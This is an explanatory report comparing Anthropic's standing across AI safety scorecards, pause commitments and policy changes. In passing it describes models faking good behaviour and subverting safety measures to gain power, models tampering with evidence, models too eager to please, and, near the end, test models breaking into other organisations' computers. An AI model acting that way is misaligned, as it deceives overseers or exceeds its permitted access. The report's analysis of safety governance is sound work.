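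Anthropic has large gaps even in its best dimension. It scored zero for having a management committee dedicated to risk and for having a central team that coordinates risk management. It scored only 10 per cent for having an advisory committee, while OpenAI scored 90 per cent for its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic asks for feedback on its executives' decisions, but no standing group has the job of giving it.

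In risk treatment, Anthropic did best on testing and reporting. It was the only company to receive 100 per cent for how often it tests its models, because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would require new tests. Anthropic's earlier change of the interval from three months to six did not lower its score, because SaferAI marked only whether the policy contained a clear schedule. Anthropic also received the highest mark, 77 per cent, for its commitments to share test results with the public, governments, staff and the board.

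Anthropic's policy scored lower on the safeguards themselves. Version 2.2 describes the ASL-2 protections in detail, but for ASL-3 it mostly states what the protections should achieve. Anthropic and OpenAI each received 40 per cent for both security and safeguards against misuse. Anthropic received 25 per cent for its plan to protect against loss of control. It said it intended to develop ways of showing that a model would not act against its developers, but gave no details of how.

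The low mark for risk analysis has a similar cause. Anthropic scored 50 per cent for defining its thresholds for dangerous abilities in words, the same as OpenAI and Meta. But the policy set no standard of protection for ASL-4, the next tier up. Under another clause, if a competitor had already built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". SaferAI objects to such clauses because they tie a company's standard to its competitors' behaviour, so standards can fall across the industry without any company formally breaking a promise. Anthropic's commitment to pause earned 50 per cent, the joint highest mark.

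Some of Anthropic's marks changed between the July 2025 score sheets and the study, although the same version of the policy was probably under review both times. This suggests that the marking is not entirely consistent. Anthropic's mark rose from 25 to 50 per cent for naming who is responsible for each risk and fell from 75 to 50 per cent for its emergency procedures. The two criteria carry equal weight, so these changes cancelled out.

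Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about individual marks. Each of those two criteria is worth about 1.6 points of the total, so changing a mark by one 25-point step changes the overall score by about 0.4 points. Three such changes could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. The fall from 35 to 34 is too small to measure reliably, and the two companies are best regarded as tied. Their lead over third-placed G42, which scored 24 per cent, is too large for such disagreements to explain.

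SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework. This could have biased its rating of G42, or it could simply mean that G42 knew what SaferAI wanted. Either way, G42's framework scored 10 points lower than Anthropic's, so the connection does not explain Anthropic's first place.

### The missing score for version 3

The Future of Life Institute lists SaferAI's ratings as last updated in July 2026 but does not give the new scores, and a search did not find them. It is therefore unclear whether the update covers version 3 of Anthropic's policy, or whether Anthropic's score went up or down.

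SaferAI's criteria suggest where version 3 would gain and lose marks. Anthropic now partly defines its threshold for automated research in numbers, such as a doubling in the rate of AI progress. OpenAI earned credit in the study for a similar threshold, which a model meets if it brings a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024.

Anthropic is likely to lose points in treatment and analysis. GovAI describes the old policy as setting out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic now uses its safety levels only for protections it already has in place, so SaferAI has fewer commitments about future models to credit. Anthropic has also weakened its promise to pause, so the 50 per cent it earned there looks hard to keep.

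SaferAI's study left out the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 and keeps alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, because SaferAI judged the older policy more comprehensive. The framework defines the risks it covers partly in numbers, including more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage. It also has thresholds for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Counting it would probably raise Anthropic's marks for risk identification and risk tolerance, though Anthropic still states no probability, which SaferAI requires for full marks.

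In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute considered both the compliance framework and the policy. It arranged the evidence for its reviewers under SaferAI's four dimensions and used version 3.2 of the policy, although version 3.3 had taken effect eight days before the cutoff. Its B− for Anthropic's safety framework is therefore based on a different set of documents from the 34 per cent score.

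## How did Anthropic do on AI Lab Watch and other rankings, and where was it not first?

Anthropic also came first on AI Lab Watch, with 27 per cent in July 2025. It has never come first in Stanford University's index of transparency, and OpenAI beat it in a 2025 study of how well companies kept their promises to the White House.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he described the site as unfunded and unaffiliated. He listed what AI developers should do to avert catastrophe, then judged how far each company did it. In May 2025 he rewrote the content from scratch, which he announced in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025).

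The new version had seven weighted categories. An archived copy of AI Lab Watch from July 13, 2025 gives these scores:

| Category | What a company should do | Weight | Anthropic | Best other company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test whether models have dangerous abilities, or how close they are | 27% | 44% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and subvert safety measures to gain power | 21% | 3% | Google DeepMind, 8% |
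| Boosting safety research | Publish research on extreme risks and help outside researchers | 14% | 68% | Google DeepMind, 56% |
| Misuse prevention | Prepare to stop customers from using models to cause catastrophes | 12% | 12% | OpenAI, 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | Prepare to protect model weights and code from the most capable attackers | 12% | 3% | Google DeepMind, 5% |
| Sharing information on risks | Tell others about incidents, risks and abilities | 8% | 35% | OpenAI, 32% |
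| Planning | Plan for dangerous abilities arriving soon and safety being hard | 6% | 14% | Google DeepMind, 26% |
| Overall | | 100% | 27% | Google DeepMind, 21% |

OpenAI came third with 17 per cent. Meta scored 5, xAI and Microsoft 3 each, and DeepSeek 1.

Risk assessment and safety research supplied more than three quarters of Anthropic's 27 points. Risk assessment contributed 11.9 points (a weight of 0.27 × a score of 44) and safety research 9.5 (0.14 × 68).

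Scheming, misuse, security and planning make up 51 per cent of the weight, and Anthropic earned only 3.3 of those 51 points. These four categories measure how well a company has prepared for AI more powerful than today's. Anthropic earned about 24 of the 49 points in the other three.

Stein-Perlman set a very high standard for preparation. By the time AI greatly speeds up research and development, a company should be ready to protect its weights "even from top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions", which in practice means the best national intelligence services. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to meet a more modest standard, which explicitly excludes defending against state programmes that specifically target the company. A company could therefore meet the ASL-3 standard and still score close to zero on preparation.

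Anthropic's low score for misuse is more surprising, because it had recently done more than its competitors. It switched on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Lab Behavior*, an online reference page, calls this the only publicly confirmed case of a model crossing a capability threshold. In *I made a new safety scorecard*, Stein-Perlman wrote that a company, almost certainly Anthropic, had now said its safeguards were "load-bearing for safety", meaning it no longer relied on the model being too weak to do serious harm. He still gave Anthropic only 12 per cent for misuse in July, though no other company got more than 5.

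He was also sceptical of the companies' tests for dangerous abilities. He ran a companion site about them, AI Safety Claims Analysis, and wrote an article titled "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims". His scepticism probably explains why the top-scoring company in risk assessment got less than half marks.

AI Lab Watch's scores reflect Stein-Perlman's worry that future AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In an online discussion that summer, he argued that a company affects this risk mostly through how well it prepares for the time when its models are dangerous. Someone who cares more about the harm that current models do would give Anthropic a very different score.

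### Google DeepMind's three wins

Google DeepMind beat Anthropic on scheming, extreme security and planning. Both labs scored close to zero on scheming and extreme security, so their order there means little. Google DeepMind's planning score was nearly twice Anthropic's.

The planning category covers how a company would evaluate and improve the safety of its systems if dangerous abilities arrived soon, and how it would use those systems to make the world safer. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a long technical paper on its approach to the safety of human-level AI, which may account for part of its lead. But planning has the smallest weight of the seven categories, so Anthropic's 12-point deficit lowered its overall score by only 0.7 points relative to Google DeepMind's.

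Stein-Perlman calls his scores and weights "largely judgment calls", but the weights would have to be very different to change the winner. With equal weights for all seven categories, Anthropic would score about 26 per cent, Google DeepMind 20 and OpenAI 15. For Google DeepMind to tie with Anthropic, the three categories it won would need about 73 per cent of the total weight instead of 39, if their weights relative to one another stayed the same. This calculation only tests the weights. Stein-Perlman also chose the categories and assigned the marks, and nobody else independently marked the same evidence.

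### The argument over the numbers

When Stein-Perlman announced the new scorecard, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information. Oliver Habryka, who helped design the site, thought the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

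Another reader asked what a score of 100, 50 or 37 per cent would mean, and nobody in the thread answered him. The score is best read as the weighted share of Stein-Perlman's list that, in his judgement, a company is doing. He says the list isn't exhaustive, partly because some important things are hard to measure. So 27 per cent is not the probability that Anthropic will avoid a catastrophe, and a company with 54 per cent would not be twice as safe.

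Anthropic's marks hardly changed after July. In the last version of the site, Stein-Perlman gave it 70 per cent for safety research, 14 for misuse and 4 for scheming, each one or two points higher than before. Its marks for risk assessment and extreme security stayed the same. OpenAI rose from 5 to 9 per cent on misuse, which narrowed Anthropic's lead in that category.

### The end of the updates

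In September 2025 Stein-Perlman posted that he was no longer maintaining the site but might return or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason, though at the launch he had said he might mostly drop the project. He now describes his work as "prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy", which means advising on how donors can do the most good for the long-term future. He may have found something he considered more useful.

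AI Lab Watch, which has closed, was the only one of the three main scorecards with whole categories for scheming and extreme security. Stein-Perlman graded seven companies on their preparation for extreme security and gave five of them zero. The AI Safety Index touches on both subjects but does not measure investment in protecting model weights.

### Lobbying, which AI Lab Watch did not score

AI Lab Watch had no category for what companies say to lawmakers. One of Stein-Perlman's critics argued that this mattered more than companies' internal work, because nothing a company is likely to do internally would make it safe to build AI much smarter than people. The critic thought companies should be judged on whether they help governments prevent or delay such AI. Stein-Perlman disagreed because he thought better preparation inside companies could reduce the danger. If the critic is right, none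 of the scorecards deserves much weight, because they mostly grade internal work.

Stein-Perlman tracked lobbying on a separate page but did not score it. In *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), he judged Anthropic's recommendations better for safety than those of other companies, "despite not including real regulation". Anthropic supported SB 53, a California transparency bill that OpenAI opposed. It also opposed federal preemption, in which Congress would override state AI laws, while OpenAI, Meta and Google supported preemption.

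A year earlier, when California was considering SB 1047, a more demanding bill, Anthropic took a weaker public position than Elon Musk, the chief executive of xAI, which now has an F in the AI Safety Index. Musk endorsed the bill. Anthropic first asked for amendments and then took a neutral position on the final version, telling the governor in a letter that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. Stein-Perlman thinks many people have read the letter as more supportive than it was.

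Stein-Perlman says Anthropic basically opposes regulation that goes beyond transparency. He also thinks that SB 53 and a similar New York bill, the RAISE Act, are too weak to make much difference, though he defers to experts who are more optimistic. He considers Anthropic better than its competitors but well short of what he wants, which is similar to its position on the scorecards.

### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

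Anthropic's weakest results come from researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and their colleagues, who grade how much companies disclose about their models. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other products build on. The researchers use 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering how a company built the model (including the training data, the workers who labelled it and the computing power), what the model is like, and how people use it.

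| Edition | Average | Anthropic | Anthropic's place | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 36 | 6th of 10 | Meta, 54 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 51 | 10th of 14 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, 85 |
| December 2025 | 41 | 46 | 4th of 13 | IBM, 95 |

For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information. For the second, they asked companies to submit reports, and many disclosed things they had not published before, so the average score rose by 21 points. The researchers then revised the indicators for the 2025 edition, and the average fell. Anthropic's fall from 51 to 46 is therefore poor evidence that it became more secretive. Over the same period, it went from 7 points below the average to 5 points above it.

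Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* credits Anthropic with naming its web crawler, ClaudeBot, and explaining how it respects websites' opt-out instructions, but gives the company zero on an indicator about the usage data that goes into training. A developer could fail that indicator and still test its models thoroughly for dangerous abilities.

The three companies that scored higher than Anthropic in Stanford's 2025 edition were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. They mainly sell AI to businesses and do not compete to build the most powerful models. Business customers may want to know where a model's training data came from, which gives these companies a reason to disclose it. The AI Safety Index includes none of the three. Eight of its nine companies, all but Z.ai, appear in Stanford's edition, and Anthropic ranks first among them, ahead of Google (41) and OpenAI (35).

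In Stanford's index, Anthropic scored lower than Meta, OpenAI and Google in 2023. In 2024 it passed OpenAI and Google but still trailed Meta, which scored 60, and Mistral, which scored 55. Meta and Mistral had released model weights for anyone to download, which earns points in the index. Releasing weights can count against a company elsewhere, because the developer can't take back a released model or stop people from removing its safeguards.

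In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for "industry-leading transparency", citing its published system prompts and its specification of how its models should behave. This is compatible with Anthropic's mark of 46 from Stanford, because the institute mostly looks for information about the behaviour and dangers of models, while the Stanford researchers also look for information about the data and labour used to make them, and Anthropic discloses much less about those.

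### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 Anthropic and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing their models internally and externally, protecting the weights, helping people recognise AI-made content, and using AI to address society's greatest challenges.

A study from August 2025 scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. The average was 53 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki, and OpenAI came first with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 received zero. The low scores may mean that the companies had weak security, or that they had said little about it publicly.

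Some of the promises have little to do with catastrophic risk. For example, a company could do a great deal to apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change while preparing badly for dangerous models. The study is also not fully independent of Stanford's index, because Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both. Both projects also give credit for public disclosure across a wide range of subjects.

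### What separates the rankings

Anthropic comes first when graders concentrate on catastrophic risk and compare it with other developers of powerful models. It does less well when they grade openness about data and labour, or include companies that don't develop such models. The Stanford results suggest that the choice of companies matters a good deal, because Anthropic would rank first in the 2025 edition if three business suppliers were left out.

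OpenAI is the main exception. It builds equally powerful models, and it beat Anthropic on the White House commitments. It also came first for risk assessment in the July 2026 AI Safety Index and scored higher than Anthropic on two of SaferAI's four dimensions. The Future of Life Institute praised OpenAI for strong external testing and comparatively broad risk assessment, and Anthropic for studying a narrower set of dangers in depth, specifically automated research and models that scheme against their developers. The case for Anthropic's lead is therefore weaker for breadth of testing than for governance or published safety research.

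| Assessment | What it measures | Anthropic's place | Anthropic's mark | First place, if not Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Safety work in six domains | 1st of 9 | C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) | |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | Written safety frameworks | 1st of 12 | 34% | |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Actions to avert catastrophic risk | 1st of 7 | 27% | |
| Stanford transparency index, 2023 | Disclosure about models | 6th of 10 | 36 out of 100 | Meta, 54 |
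| Stanford transparency index, 2024 | Disclosure about models | 10th of 14 | 51 out of 100 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, 85 |
| Stanford transparency index, 2025 | Disclosure about models, with revised indicators | 4th of 13 | 46 out of 100 | IBM, 95 |
| White House commitments study, 2025 | Public evidence of keeping eight promises | Behind OpenAI, among 16 | Below 83% | OpenAI, 83% |

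## Why do Anthropic's absolute grades stay low?

Anthropic's grades stay low because the graders compare it with what they think safe development requires, and no AI company does all of that. They want a numerical limit on risk, safety tests audited by outsiders, a credible plan for controlling AI much more capable than today's, and a promise to stop if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic has at most part of each, and in February 2026 it withdrew most of its promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute's panel also criticised its military work.

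### No number for acceptable risk

SaferAI gave Anthropic only 7 per cent for its risk tolerance, mostly because the policy puts no number on the risk the company will accept.

A statement that deserved full marks would give both a severity and a probability. To use invented figures, a company might commit to keeping the yearly chance that someone uses its models to kill more than 1,000 people with a biological weapon below 1 in 10,000. If it estimated that 50 groups a year would try, and that an unprotected model would give each a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the yearly risk without safeguards would be about 50 × 0.001, or 5 per cent, which is 500 times the limit. The safeguards would therefore have to stop all but 1 in 500 attempts, and testers could check whether they do.

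This method's weakness is that someone has to guess the inputs. If 500 groups would try instead of 50, the safeguards must stop all but 1 attempt in 5,000. Anthropic explains in its account of the 2026 rewrite why better evidence is hard to get. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish.

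Anthropic probably lost marks for this delay as well, because the panel looks for such trials. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run one on the flagship model under review.

In its first risk report under the new policy, from February 2026, Anthropic gave its overall verdicts in words, not numbers. It called the risk from sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and used the same phrase for known chemical and biological weapons. It called the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from novel weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty". A reader can't tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million. Anthropic's page of policy updates describes these reports as quantifying risk, which overstates their precision.

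The report's one relevant figure is that Anthropic prioritizes forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. But the report doesn't give the starting likelihood. If it is 2 per cent, an increase of half would raise it to 3 per cent, and if it is 10 per cent, to 15 per cent.

Thresholds described in words are also hard to apply. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that crossing it was getting harder to rule out and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and kept only a more demanding one, a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

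A company that can't give an exact probability could still publish its rough guesses, such as the 50 groups in the example above. Experts on terrorism or biology could then correct those guesses, which they can't do with a description like "very low".

One panel member also complained that the leading companies use an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and don't discuss how they choose which risks to study. The second complaint is unfair to Anthropic, whose February report has an appendix on its criteria. But Anthropic did narrow its policy. As GovAI notes, version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to cyber operations, and Anthropic didn't explain why. In April, Anthropic published an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's separate compliance framework does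 have a threshold for cyberattacks.

### Who checks the tests?

Reviewers wrote that Anthropic has "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The Future of Life Institute uses separate indicators to assess whether outside experts verify the quality and accuracy of a company's own safety tests, and whether unaffiliated experts get meaningful access to a model before release. It found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests.

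METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but an audit in the panel's sense would go further. An outside expert who reads a risk report can find gaps in the reasoning and disagree in public, and few other companies invite this. However, the reviewer starts from the tests that Anthropic chose to run. An auditor would examine how the company ran its tests, repeat some of them and choose others.

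Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets strict independence rules for reviewers. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

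However, Anthropic has to commission such a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for an outsider to judge the conclusions. Version 3.0 defines "highly capable" as able to fit two years of AI progress into one. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models required a review yet, though it was already running pilots. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy at Anthropic, has said the bar is high because outside review is still experimental and Anthropic didn't want to be bound to it if no suitable reviewer was available.

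Anthropic has since tightened some of the rules and loosened others. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic allowed different reviewers to read different sections, so possibly no reviewer will see the whole argument. It also now promises to show the full report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

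A similar gap affects Anthropic's governance grade. The panel gave Anthropic credit for its whistleblowing policy, but the Future of Life Institute found that even the leading companies score at or near zero on what happens after someone files a report, such as standards for investigating it and checks on whether the system works.

### The D+ for existential safety

Existential safety is Anthropic's worst domain. The reviewers concluded that no company had a published, detailed and credible strategy for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better than the rest only because they have done more research on the subject and supported outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Several said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards AI that improves itself, at the risk of permanently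 losing control.

Anthropic's own policy supports much of this criticism. In version 3.0, Anthropic sets out what any developer should be able to show once AI can do the work of a top research team:

- Even well-funded states can't use the developer's models, or steal them, to cause a catastrophe.
- Employees can't get round the internal rules, and neither can the chief executive.
- The models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and the developer has considered that they may have tampered with the evidence.

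Anthropic's plans for itself are more modest. They include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, and regular assessments of how Claude behaves. Anthropic expects to lead the industry but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". A D+ seems reasonable for a company that has described a standard and admitted it may not meet it.

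The gap is large in security, for example. RAND, an American research organisation, has a five-level scale for protecting model weights. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for AI that can automate research, which would require protecting the weights from theft by states. Anthropic quotes RAND's view that level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

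The panel also doubted the research itself. Anthropic is known for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. One reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention", since finding a dangerous tendency doesn't remove it, and that studying a model's internals means ignoring the setting in which people use it. Another criticised reliance on alignment, training a model to behave as intended, saying that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, arguably happened because models were too eager to please or obey.

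The point about detection is only partly right, because detection can prevent harm if a company is willing to withhold a model when it finds a dangerous tendency. But the reviewers had just seen Anthropic weaken its promise to do that. Anthropic also does preventive work, such as building classifiers, which the Future of Life Institute counts as a constructive attempt. These protect against misuse by people but do little about a model that has dangerous goals of its own.

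Anthropic's low score in existential safety kept its overall grade at a C+. Its average in that domain was below 1.7. A C (2.0) there would have raised its overall score from 2.66 to at least 2.71, just above the line for a B−.

### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. GovAI reads this as an implied promise to pause whenever Anthropic couldn't make a model safe enough.

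The promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it into the clause that SaferAI objects to, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor's were weaker, and would then also press the American government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and GovAI points out that it made every commitment conditional in principle.

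In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares its promises in the two versions.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't make a dangerous model safe enough | Doesn't train or deploy it, though interim measures can fill a gap | Publishes its view of the risks and may continue |
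| Anthropic is clearly ahead of all competitors | Same promise | Delays until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every close competitor has strong safety measures | Same promise | Delays until it matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | May lower its own safeguards | Makes no promise to delay |
| AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Must protect model weights against theft by states | Recommends such protection to the whole industry |

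The two remaining promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, and only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon build such a model or strong evidence that every company close to building one can make a strong case for its safety. Neither condition is met in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards or keeps them secret. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. Karnofsky has said that this part of the policy mainly signals Anthropic's intentions and isn't a serious attempt to solve the coordination problem.

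Anthropic did add some obligations for the case where it continues. If it relies heavily on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose, to justify a risky model, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also publish a comparison with its competitors and say what it did to encourage regulation. It promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small.

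Marginal risk is a misleading standard. If three companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would barely help, because attackers would use one of the others. All three then keep selling, although the world would be much safer if they all stopped.

#### The panel's charge

The July 2026 panel treated the retreat as a problem for the whole industry. One reviewer wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and others complained of moving goalposts. In its conclusion, the Future of Life Institute wrote that the weakened pledges troubled the reviewers most. It told Anthropic to reverse the change and said that a promise to pause must not depend on what competitors do.

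Other leading companies have also weakened their promises to pause, which fits the charge but doesn't prove that they followed Anthropic. The panel has a stronger argument when it agrees with SaferAI that such conditions let one careless company lower the standard for all of them.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that risk to the world depends on all developers together. If a careful company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

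Anthropic also gives three practical reasons for changing its old policy. Tests can't show clearly when a model has crossed a threshold, so it is hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments, especially the American one, have come to favour competitiveness over safety. And one company might not have been able to reach the policy's higher levels alone. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining those levels weakly enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

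Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, has defended the rewrite at length. He says the policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to try out practices that could later become law, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause by one company, he says, was never a main aim.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when it set a target that was difficult but possible. To resist jailbreaks about biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to coordinate product teams, researchers, business partners and customers who wanted exemptions, and he doubts that all of this would have happened without the policy. But for the higher levels, Anthropic's leaders thought they might need protection against state-backed thieves within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build it in that time without pausing, perhaps for years,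 or slowing down almost as much.

He also thinks that a pause by Anthropic alone would backfire in the current political climate, because the company would look alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances but doubts that he could define them well enough in advance to promise one. He concedes that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that.

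Critics replied that Anthropic had encouraged this impression. One said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise, though Karnofsky had seen few specific examples. A third disputed his account of the political climate by pointing to the European Union's code of practice, under which companies agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and one critic raised the family's financial interest in the company.

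#### GovAI's mixed verdict

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, the GovAI researchers who analysed version 3.0, were rather negative about it at first and became more positive. They write that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and carries on anyway would have less effect. A pause would also have been a convincing warning to the world.

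But Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to play down the risks. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something in return. They prefer the third. They value the risk reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company, and the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic reports its progress on. They also note that Anthropic hasn't lowered any safeguard already in place.

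They remain critical of how much Anthropic judges for itself, since it sets its own goals and decides what to black out. They think it could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

Much of the dispute depends on whether Anthropic would have paused if its old promise had required it. If not, the promise gave false comfort, and Anthropic was right to drop it. Anthropic dropped it before it required a pause, so nobody will find out. Karnofsky's case against a unilateral pause is plausible, but a company in Anthropic's position would make the same case if it just didn't want to stop. The graders are right to give less credit for the new policy's promises, and GovAI is right that the risk reports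 give outsiders new information.

### Why the overall score barely moved

None of this shows in Anthropic's overall score, which fell by only 0.01 between winter 2025 and July 2026. Its grade for safety frameworks even rose, though the promise to pause should count most in that domain. Reviewers judged its framework the most detailed of all and gave credit for its outside reviews and for naming a responsible executive.

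The changes in the six domains largely cancelled out. By letter grade, Anthropic gained 1.4 points across the four domains that rose and lost 1.1 across the two that fell. The exact averages behind the letters fell by only about 0.06 in total across the six domains.

Grading the retreat more harshly would not have changed much either, because safety frameworks count for only a sixth of the total. If every reviewer had lowered the grade by a full letter, from a B− to a C−, Anthropic's overall score would have dropped by 0.17 to 2.49, still a C+ and ahead of OpenAI's 2.28. With its other grades unchanged, Anthropic would have lost first place only if its safety frameworks grade had fallen to roughly an F.

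### Military use

The Future of Life Institute added an indicator for military use in 2026. It covers how far a company supplies AI for purposes such as targeting, surveillance and autonomous weapons, and what policies and safeguards govern that work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military use of their models but reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The reviewers explicitly considered military use only for Anthropic, which had moved into national security work early. They criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

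The evidence for that link is thin. Press reports say that the American military used AI to help plan its air attacks on Iran, and that the strike killed around 120 children. It has not been established whether Claude played any part in choosing the target. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told journalists he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg published his comments on June 10, a week after the institute had sent its evidence to the reviewers.

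Anthropic's red lines rule out domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February it held to them by refusing the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, and it lost the contract, according to press reports that the Future of Life Institute cites. One reviewer praised the red lines as "good" and "hard". Anthropic received the highest grade for current harms, a B−, so criticism can't have lowered its grade very much.

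The red lines still leave a large gap. A system that suggests targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, so Claude can contribute to a strike that kills civilians without Anthropic breaking its own limits. Amodei's answer points to another problem. If a company doesn't know how a customer used its model, it can't be sure the customer followed the rules. The institute has asked Anthropic for stronger safeguards on military use.

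## Do the scorecards measure safety or disclosure?

The scorecards mostly measure what companies disclose, because the graders have little other evidence. Anthropic's lead doesn't come from disclosure alone, though. Without the two domains of the AI Safety Index that most reward publishing, its lead over OpenAI would shrink but probably not disappear. The scores are a weaker guide to what happens inside a company than to what it discloses. In 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Some of these break-ins happened before the July grades, but the graders didn't know about them.

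### What the graders can't check

The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. For example, one of its indicators records whether companies have kept a promise from a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework. The grading sheet lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", based on Anthropic's own answer to the survey. It lists OpenAI's as still in progress. The difference may be real, or Anthropic may have judged itself more generously.

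The institute also admits that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little. It can't see how well companies protect their model weights, so it looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks from their models. A company could do that assessment well and still leave its weights easy to steal.

Safety culture is just as hard to judge from outside, and the panel had only documents to work from. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). He objected mainly to the pace of development, and other employees may disagree with him, but he had seen both companies from the inside.

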